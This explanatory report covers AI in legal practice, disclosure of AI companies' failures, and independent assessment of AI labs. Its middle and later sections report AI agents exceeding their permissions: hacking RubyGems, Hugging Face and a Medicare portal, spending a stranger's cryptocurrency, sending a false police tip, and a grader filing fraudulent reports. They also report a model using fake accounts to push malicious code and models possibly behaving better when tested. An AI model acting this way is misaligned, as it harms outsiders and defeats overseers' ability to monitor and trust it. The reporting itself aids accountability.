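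An audit of 188 of these cases, all won by debt buyers, found that 4% should have failed outright, for example because the debt was too old. In 10%, the debt buyer should have received less money. Worledge and colleagues then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant gave a recommendation on each of seven legal requirements and quoted the passages it relied on, so students could check them.

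Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right about 88% of the time without the assistant and about 94% with it, so errors fell by almost half. The assistant alone scored about 93%, so students who checked its work added roughly one percentage point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided.

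The results are less certain for the cases that matter most, because only 11 of the reviews involved a defect serious enough to defeat the whole claim. Unaided students rejected eight of them and aided students rejected nine. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But a debt case has about 55 pages and a fixed checklist, whereas the reader in a large lawsuit may have to search 100,000 e-mails without knowing what the damaging one looks like.

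Worledge and colleagues also summarise two earlier trials. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that among 59 law students, those given GPT-4 drafted documents much faster at about the same quality. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Highlighting and quotations both direct a reader to the evidence, which may be why they helped when summaries did not.

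In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 legal-aid staff paid AI tools for one or two months. Afterwards, 90% said they had become more productive, though only a quarter reported a medium to high increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*. The study randomly assigned extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, but everyone had the tools, so there was no comparison group without AI. Participants also judged their own productivity.

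Chien and Kim note that low-income Americans lack adequate help with 90% of their civil legal problems. If lawyers now help with 10 problems in every 100, working 20% faster would let them help with only 12. Chien and Kim therefore expect more from tools that legal-aid lawyers design for the public to use directly than from tools for the lawyers themselves.

LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that 74% of legal aid organisations use AI, compared with 37% of the wider legal profession. But the figures come from different surveys, and Everlaw, which ran the legal aid survey, sells legal software.

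Public defenders, who represent criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer, also check the work of police and prosecutors. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in public defence. The interviewees saw the most promise in using AI to review large volumes of digital evidence and the least in using it for courtroom work and strategy. They named cost, confidentiality and poor tools as obstacles. Researchers working with New Jersey's public defenders tried using AI to answer legal questions and to search past court decisions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that neither was accurate enough or easy enough to verify, so the researchers built a search tool for the office's own past briefs instead.

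### Which lawsuits become worth bringing

A law firm that works for a contingency fee earns nothing if it loses, so it should take a case only if the chance of winning, multiplied by its share of the award, exceeds its costs. Suppose that the firm's share is a third and that AI cuts the cost of reading documents to a fifth. The four cases below are invented.

| Case ($ thousand) | Award | Chance of winning | Expected fee | Reading | Other costs | Total by hand | Total with AI |
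|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured warehouse worker | 900 | 50% | 150 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 84 |
| Unpaid overtime at a retail chain | 1,500 | 40% | 200 | 150 | 90 | 240 | 120 |
| Faulty car part | 3,000 | 30% | 300 | 250 | 150 | 400 | 200 |
| Chemical leak | 12,000 | 10% | 400 | 500 | 600 | 1,100 | 700 |

The firm would take the injured worker's case with or without AI. AI makes the overtime and car-part cases worth bringing because reading was their largest cost. In the car-part case, the firm used to need a 40% chance of winning to break even, and now it needs only 20%. The chemical leak case would not be worth bringing even if reading cost nothing, because the firm would still have to pay $600,000, mostly for scientists to testify about who fell ill and why.

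A contingency-fee firm is in a better position than the newspaper because it keeps a third of whatever it wins. It also keeps all the money it saves on reading, whereas a firm that bills by the hour loses income when its staff read faster.

But the carmaker can buy the same tools, and the firm expects a profit of only $100,000. Any of three responses would eliminate that profit. The carmaker could hand over five times as many documents, which would bring the reading cost back to $250,000. It could use AI to draft 25 extra motions (formal requests to the judge) that cost the firm $4,000 each to answer. Or it could prepare its defence so well that the firm's chance of winning falls from 30% to 20%.

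The carmaker also has more reason to spend than the plaintiff's firm. If a hundred other drivers might sue over the same part, the carmaker could sensibly spend more than $3 million to win the first case, while the firm can earn at most $1 million from it. Plaintiffs' firms can partly offset this imbalance by pooling their cases, as they often do when a product has injured many people.

Judges can limit these tactics, and AI may help the plaintiffs. American companies often object to discovery by arguing that searching their files would cost too much for the size of the case. That objection is weaker if software can do the search for $10,000. Judges can also penalise a company that buries the important documents under irrelevant ones.

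More lawsuits would not necessarily mean more public scrutiny. The carmaker's own software might find the engineer's warning in the first week, and the company could then offer the driver $2 million to keep the document secret. The driver and the law firm would get money, but other people with the same car would not learn about the warning. Lawsuits against AI companies likewise inform the public only when documents come out in court.

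Researchers could test the prediction about costs by comparing types of lawsuit. If cheaper document review leads to more lawsuits, the number of cases that depend on internal documents, such as overtime claims, should grow faster than the number that depend on expert witnesses.

### Invented citations and crowded courts

AI systems sometimes produce convincing references to court decisions that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The list had 206 entries in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 1,545 by June 4, 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. The list grew by about four cases a day up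 to June 2026 and about five a day after that.

These cases are still rare. Americans file about 15 million civil cases a year in state courts, so even if all 1,492 had come in one year, they would be about one in 10,000. The true number of invented citations is certainly higher, because the list leaves out those no court noticed. Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were many more. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

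Lawyers who cite invented decisions do not always lose. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, pointed out that the other side and the court waste time and money looking for decisions that do not exist, and that the judges falsely named as having written them may be harmed too.

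Accurate AI-drafted filings could burden the courts more than false ones. Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more lawsuits. The Los Angeles court already reviews as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. At four minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. If the number doubled without new staff, each case would get two minutes. An AI assistant that cut review time by 26% would let the same staff handle only about 35% more cases. By overloading reviewers, AI would help debt buyers get past one of the few checks on their claims.

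AI also helps people on the other side of these cases. About three quarters of civil cases in state courts involve at least one person who cannot afford a lawyer. Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants* notes that most people already own a phone that can run the tools. Someone who would once have ignored a debt buyer's lawsuit can ask a chatbot to draft a reply, and the company then has to prove that the money is owed. This scrutiny was rare when 94% of defendants did not respond.

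A chatbot that helps someone sue a powerful defendant will also help them draft a hopeless lawsuit against a neighbour, and a person without legal training is less likely than a lawyer to notice a false citation. It is unclear how many people now go to court with a chatbot's help or how often they win. The effect on scrutiny of the powerful depends on both, and on whether courts get enough staff or software to handle the extra filings.

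### Whether the need for a signature protects jobs

A lawyer has to sign each filing and take the blame if it is wrong. Judges fine the lawyer who filed an invented citation, not the company that made the software. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a new court rule requiring anyone who files a document to verify that the legal authorities in it exist and are cited accurately. This responsibility may not stop AI from emptying law firms, although some people argue that it will.

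But the signature requirement protects only the jobs of the people who sign. A paralegal cannot sign a court filing for a client, and a partner who takes responsibility for reading done by ten paralegals can do the same for reading done by one program. If the argument is right, lawyers will keep their jobs, but the people who work under them may lose theirs. The British figures fit this pattern, with more solicitors and fewer paralegal vacancies. The American figures do not, at least up to 2025.

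Responsibility could still protect junior jobs if it created enough checking. Suppose AI saves 20 hours on drafting a brief with 40 citations, and a paralegal needs ten minutes to check each one. The checking takes nearly seven hours, or a third of the time saved. Specialised legal research software does still make mistakes. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found error rates of 17% to 33%, though current versions may well be better. But much of the checking can be automated too. Charlotin offers a program that looks for false references before a lawyer files them.

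Liability also probably doesn't make lawyers check as carefully as the argument assumes. If a paralegal's time costs $60 an hour, skipping those seven hours saves about $400. A $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of getting caught costs $100 on average. Damage to the lawyer's reputation is a bigger deterrent, and fines can be much larger, but the number of cases in Charlotin's list kept rising after more than two years of judges punishing lawyers. More lawyers were also using AI, so individual lawyers may have become more careful even as the total grew.

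The similar rule for audit opinions did not keep enough council auditors in work in England.

The number of jobs that a signature requirement protects depends on what the signer must do before signing. Software can check that a decision exists and that a quotation matches it, so the rule that UNC Law Library describes may create little work for paralegals. Requiring a person to read every cited decision would create much more work, but it would also make suing a carmaker more expensive.

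## How the public learns of AI companies' failures

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company in order to keep shares they had already earned. They were also forbidden to mention the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the clause threatening people's shares. Days later Piper published company documents from April 2023 that contained the clause and carried his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises.

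The agreements may have hidden other failures too, since they silenced the people best placed to reveal them.

### Eight cases and who revealed them

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data.

Most of the cases from 2026 involve AI agents that did things nobody had authorised. On May 11 agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. RubyGems noticed within a day but did not know whose agents they were. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) traced them to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, using only the packages, which anyone could download.

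Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on July 16 that AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected it. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* that Reuters found the agent had been loose for a week before the company noticed.

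In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. The Australian government announced the breach on September 24 (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). On June 26, another OpenAI model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to complete a test. OpenAI discovered this in September and disclosed it in mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

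Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18. The police website marked it as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police spoke publicly while Anthropic was still preparing its report. The report, published on October 9, also described a case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped.

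In the last case, news outlets reported in late September that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $70 billion. The Financial Times then obtained documents that put it near $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. When a customer buys AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full payment, while OpenAI counts only its share of certain sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure restated OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and $70 billion may be the fairer figure for that comparison, but the public saw it without an explanation of how it was calculated.

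| Case | Who worked out what had happened | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Former employees | A reporter with leaked documents | At least 13 months |
| Hacker in OpenAI's messages | OpenAI | A reporter with unnamed sources | More than a year |
| Attack on RubyGems | Outside researchers | The same researchers | Four months |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI | The Australian government | 14 weeks |
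| Stranger's crypto wallet | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nearly four months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days |
| False tip to police | Anthropic | Philadelphia police, then Anthropic | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI's revenue figure | Reporters with investor documents | The same reporters | About two weeks |

### What companies find and what they miss

The public would probably never have heard about the Medicare breach or the false tip without the companies' own reviews. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed the breach in 12 weeks, and nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to look through the spam. The companies also told the agencies concerned, which OpenAI had not done after the 2023 hack.

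The table can't show how often companies report their own failures, because its cases are few and were chosen for variety. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, and giving each its own row would make the company appear to reveal nearly everything. But OpenAI created its page of cases only after the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face announced before OpenAI did. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had also told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in (Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI might have published the other cases anyway, but the order of events suggests that outside exposure pushed it to disclose more.

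Documents released by Australia's parliament show how long each stage of the delay in the Medicare case lasted, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent broke in on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it e-mailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and staff found the message the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the government told the public five days after that.

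The breach was announced 97 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed it, OpenAI then investigated for 29 days, and Australian officials investigated for another 14. A law requiring companies to report a breach within three days of finding it would have shortened the delay by about 26 days, but it would not have fixed the poor monitoring that caused most of the delay.

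The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a complete account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Altman met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and did not mention the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His own government was not eager for publicity either. Its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the public got the emails only because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them.

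OpenAI's monitoring has probably improved. It published one incident from October 6 within ten days, and it now monitors all its training and testing traffic for such behaviour. Most of its 19 cases date from May or June, which could mean that its agents behaved worst then or that it searched those months most carefully.

Outsiders found cases that OpenAI had missed. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, pointed out that OpenAI had either failed to find the RubyGems attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 supports the first explanation in *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's staff learned about the attack from outside researchers. Another independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two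 Hugging Face accounts and probed the site in May, two months before the known break-in. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered events on that date and that it had told Hugging Face privately about the additional activity. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in if it had noticed the agents' behaviour in May.

Altman promised in October that OpenAI would publish more incidents, and said none were as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). He can only have meant the incidents OpenAI had found. A list of known failures doesn't show how many remain undiscovered, but researchers can sometimes estimate the number.

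In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. After the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, all its clients had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for what Andersen had missed. Many more frauds came to light at these companies than at others. Dyck and colleagues concluded that in normal times only about a third of frauds become known.

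A similar estimate for AI companies would need two separate searches. Suppose a company lists 20 incidents, and outside researchers, working without that list, find five, two of which are on it. This suggests that the company catches two in five incidents, so the true total would be about 50. That would probably be too low, because both searches would easily find an incident that damages somebody's website, but the researchers couldn't find one that leaves no trace outside the company. A usable estimate would also need far more cases than the few outsiders have found so far.

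### What lawsuits have brought out

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. The lawsuit, Musk v. OpenAI, has since made public many private e-mails, notes and testimony.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid". He returned to the job within days. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was on the board when it dismissed Altman, testified that he had sent its independent members a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Reporters had already pieced together much of this from unnamed sources, but Sutskever was under oath. He conceded that much of his evidence came from another executive, so his testimony is stronger evidence of what he told the board than of what Altman did.

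In June 2025, a ruling in a copyright lawsuit brought by authors described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, starting in 2021, which the company had not publicized. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, avoiding a December trial that would probably have made more of its documents public.

Lawsuits reveal facts that bear on what the person suing wants to prove. Musk's case produced detailed evidence about who promised what when OpenAI was founded, but much less about whether its models are safe. He also owns a rival AI company, and few other critics could afford such a case. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police would have had little to gain from suing, since neither appears to have lost much money.

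### Employees who speak up

US law gives some protection to employees who report crimes or fraud on investors. But many decisions that worry AI researchers are legal, such as releasing a model after hurried tests. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that keep employees silent about risks and to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from reporting violations to regulators. US securities rules forbid agreements that do this.

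California closed part of the gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars the developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who found the same danger would have to rely on older laws. A safety researcher who revealed the Medicare breach might also have to rely on them, because the breach fell far below those thresholds. She could argue that breaking into a government computer is a crime, but a court might disagree.

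The same law requires companies to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. But the reports are confidential, and the state will publish only an anonymized summary each year. Officials may therefore learn much that voters and journalists do not.

Employees are an important source on AI companies' failures because they often expose wrongdoing at other companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

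An AI company that automates its own work will have fewer people who might report wrongdoing. Suppose that everyone who sees some wrongdoing has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people see it, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it. If ten see it, the chance falls to 18%. Anyone who reports it is also easier to identify among ten people, because the company can question ten much more thoroughly than a hundred. If that risk halves each person's chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does falls to about 10%.

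In one case OpenAI published, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Forlini reports that an automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, did not consistently mark this behaviour as wrong. In the incident of October 6, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. A human grader might also have missed the break-in, but one who noticed it could have told a colleague, a regulator or a reporter.

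AI agents also leave records that human employees do not. The agents in several of OpenAI's cases wrote down their doubts about whether they had permission, and a court could order the company to hand over those notes. AI systems might also report wrongdoing themselves. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities to fraud at a fictional company. But a company can train its models not to do this, and it decides how long to keep their notes. Kitts and colleagues had no access to the RubyGems agents' reasoning. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies that automate more of their work have fewer whistleblowers.

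### Who pays the reporters who cover AI

Specialist knowledge helped Piper break the story of OpenAI's exit agreements. She worked for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that depends partly on grants. Vox discloses that one donor, the BEMC Foundation, got much of its money from an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and says that donors have no influence over its articles. The documents were real and Altman apologised for the practice they described, so a suspicion that Anthropic's friends had paid for an attack on OpenAI would not make the story false.

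The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, places early-career journalists in newsrooms and pays for reporting on AI. This gives a newsroom a specialist it might not be able to afford from subscriptions alone. Tarbell's donors have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds research into catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tarbell says its donors do not control what its journalists write.

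Even so, donors can influence which subjects get covered. Scott, Bunce and Wright interviewed journalists and foundation staff for *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019) and found that foundations did not try to dictate stories, but that their money drew journalists towards certain subjects and towards work with a measurable outcome. On AI, that might mean many articles about dangerous future models and few about a software contract at the county welfare office, which is closer to what local papers used to cover.

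AI companies also pay news publishers through licensing deals and grants. No published study appears to have tested whether this changes how the publishers cover them. The nearest evidence concerns advertising. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that advertised more with them. Reuter and Zitzewitz's *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006) found that personal finance magazines favoured the funds of companies that advertised in them, while The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal showed no such bias. Small and specialised publications may therefore be more prone to this bias.

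The few known examples of publishers covering AI companies while receiving money from one are reassuring. The Financial Times signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in April 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund Axios newsrooms in four more cities. The Financial Times still published the lower revenue figure, and Axios corrected its own report of the higher one. But outsiders cannot see which stories an editor decided not to pursue. An advertiser can leave at short notice, whereas a licensing deal usually runs for years, so any pressure on coverage should be strongest shortly before renewal. Researchers could track a publisher's critical coverage before and after it signs a deal, and again near renewal, and compare it with coverage at similar publishers without deals.

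A publisher that relies on an AI company's model may find it expensive to fall out with that company. McClatchy's writing tool, for example, runs on Claude. Sources whose names end up in a chatbot's records also face a greater risk when the story is about the chatbot's maker. There seems to be no research on whether either problem has affected coverage.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits as part of its defence against Musk. Several had criticised OpenAI's plan to give its business a more conventional corporate structure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home during dinner. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53, which Encode supported, including messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees.

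Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said several groups had begun to oppose the company after Musk sued it, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Kwon said that a group that joins a lawsuit should expect questions. Encode denied that Musk had funded it.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for some of the recipients. Musk had given millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that received a subpoena, and a campaign's funding can matter in a lawsuit. The explanation is less convincing as a reason to seek Encode's messages about a state law unrelated to OpenAI's structure, or to subpoena the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group that said it had no connection with Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist,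 congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the demands did not seem "great".

Whatever OpenAI intended, a demand for a list of contacts can frighten off sources. A former employee thinking of calling a watchdog group now has to consider whether the company might one day see her name in a court file. A nonprofit that publishes research may not qualify for the shield laws that protect reporters' sources. The burden is also uneven. OpenAI already has a large legal team on the lawsuit and can add seven subpoenas to that team's work, while a group with one or two employees may have to stop its other work to answer one. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover his organisation.

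### Data centres and the local press

The physical side of the AI industry is mostly a subject for local reporters. Companies planning data centres negotiate with towns and counties over land, water, electricity and tax breaks, and they often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements first. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of the 31 local governments he examined in Virginia had signed one. Developers say that without secrecy, landowners would raise their prices and rivals would learn their plans. That is a fair reason for secrecy while a company is buying land, but it is a weak one by the time a council votes.

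In June 2025, county supervisors in Tucson, Arizona, voted to sell land for a data centre called Project Blue without naming the company that would use it. Arizona Luminaria, a nonprofit newsroom, found a 2023 county memo that identified the company as Amazon Web Services. After crowded public meetings, the city council voted unanimously in August against annexing the site, a step that would have given it city water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, so the exposure changed the project's terms but did not stop it. Residents might have objected just as strongly to an unnamed company, but knowing the name allowed them to look up its record elsewhere.

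The Oregonian needed legal help to find out how much water Google's data centres used in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. When it asked for the figures in 2021, the city called them a trade secret and sued the newspaper to keep them private, with Google paying the city's legal costs. The city gave up after 13 months. The records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water and that its use had nearly tripled in five years. The Oregonian is one of the largest papers in the region and had free help from a press freedom group. The Southern Illinoisan, with its three news reporters, would have struggled to keep up a legal fight like that.

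These cases, like the prize-winning investigations that used AI, are successes. A data-centre deal that no reporter covered leaves almost no trace, and nobody seems to have documented a clear example. Such deals probably exist, because rural counties offer cheap land and often have few reporters or none. Researchers could check by matching data-centre approvals with Medill's list of news deserts, then comparing the tax breaks and secrecy agreements there with those in places that still have a newspaper.

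Accountants may eventually reveal part of what reporters miss. American accounting rules require local governments to report how much revenue they give up through tax breaks. The figure usually appears a year or more after the vote on a tax break, and the government does not have to name the company that benefits.

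## Independent assessors of AI companies

An independent assessor is an outside body that examines an AI company's models or safety claims. Reporters and researchers often learn of a failure only after somebody leaks a document or an AI agent breaks into someone else's website. Assessors actively look for problems, and a few of them now work inside the companies.

### Who the assessors are

The best-known independent assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Donors pay for most of its work. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from the leading companies' employees, but the companies let it use their models without charge. It can examine only what each company agrees to show it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint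 assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In other projects that year, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before their release. Companies give it this access by agreement and could withdraw it, but the institute is still willing to contradict them. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An assessor's own tests can therefore harm outsiders. Newer models behaved better, but the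 institute and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether this was because of better training or because the models had realised they were being tested.

Private firms have begun to do similar work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, along with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has trained many of its staff on Claude and sells services built on the model, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

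Regulators can demand documents whether or not the company agrees.

| Assessor | Who pays | Access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly donors, plus free use of AI models | Whatever the company grants | METR's conclusions, after any redactions |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Models before release, by agreement | Findings the institute decides to publish |
| A private firm | Usually the company it examines | Set by contract | Set by contract |
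| US Federal Trade Commission | Mostly US taxpayers | Documents and testimony it can compel | Usually little until it brings or settles a case |

### METR's review of the August risk report

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. One section covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A security blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the previous rating was "very low".

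Anthropic argues that its models probably lack hidden abilities strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and probably have no severe harmful tendencies that the company has failed to notice. It also argues that if a model did try to cause harm, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

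Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Similarly, a financial auditor who thought a profit figure was about right but distrusted the records behind it could not give a clean opinion.

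An agreement based on limited abilities also goes out of date quickly. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. That length had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Completing longer tasks is not the same as being more able to cause a catastrophe, but the review covered models from July and its main reason was already weaker when it appeared in late October.

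An outsider with only the public version of Anthropic's risk report could still have concluded that the company's safeguards sometimes failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the report's admissions, including that AI agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and that a production training run had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. He also noticed that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. A careful reader might even have guessed, like METR, that the models' limited abilities were a better reason for calm than the safeguards.

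The examples missing from the public evidence led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than that evidence suggested. An outside reader could not have known what those examples contained, so she could learn from METR's review that the public evidence was too favorable, but not by how much. If it had led her to expect monitors to catch nine in ten dangerous actions, the true figure might be eight in ten or four in ten.

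### Better access and missing evidence

METR's next project at Anthropic was much deeper. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on staffing, computing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

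In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had this time used its right to redact, removing most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the technology is as risky as Anthropic believes, teaching rivals how to speed up their research would endanger people, so this is a serious reason. It is also convenient for the company, and only Anthropic and METR can check whether each cut fits it. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

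*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what public readers had missed. In August, Anthropic told them that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR worked out from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.3.

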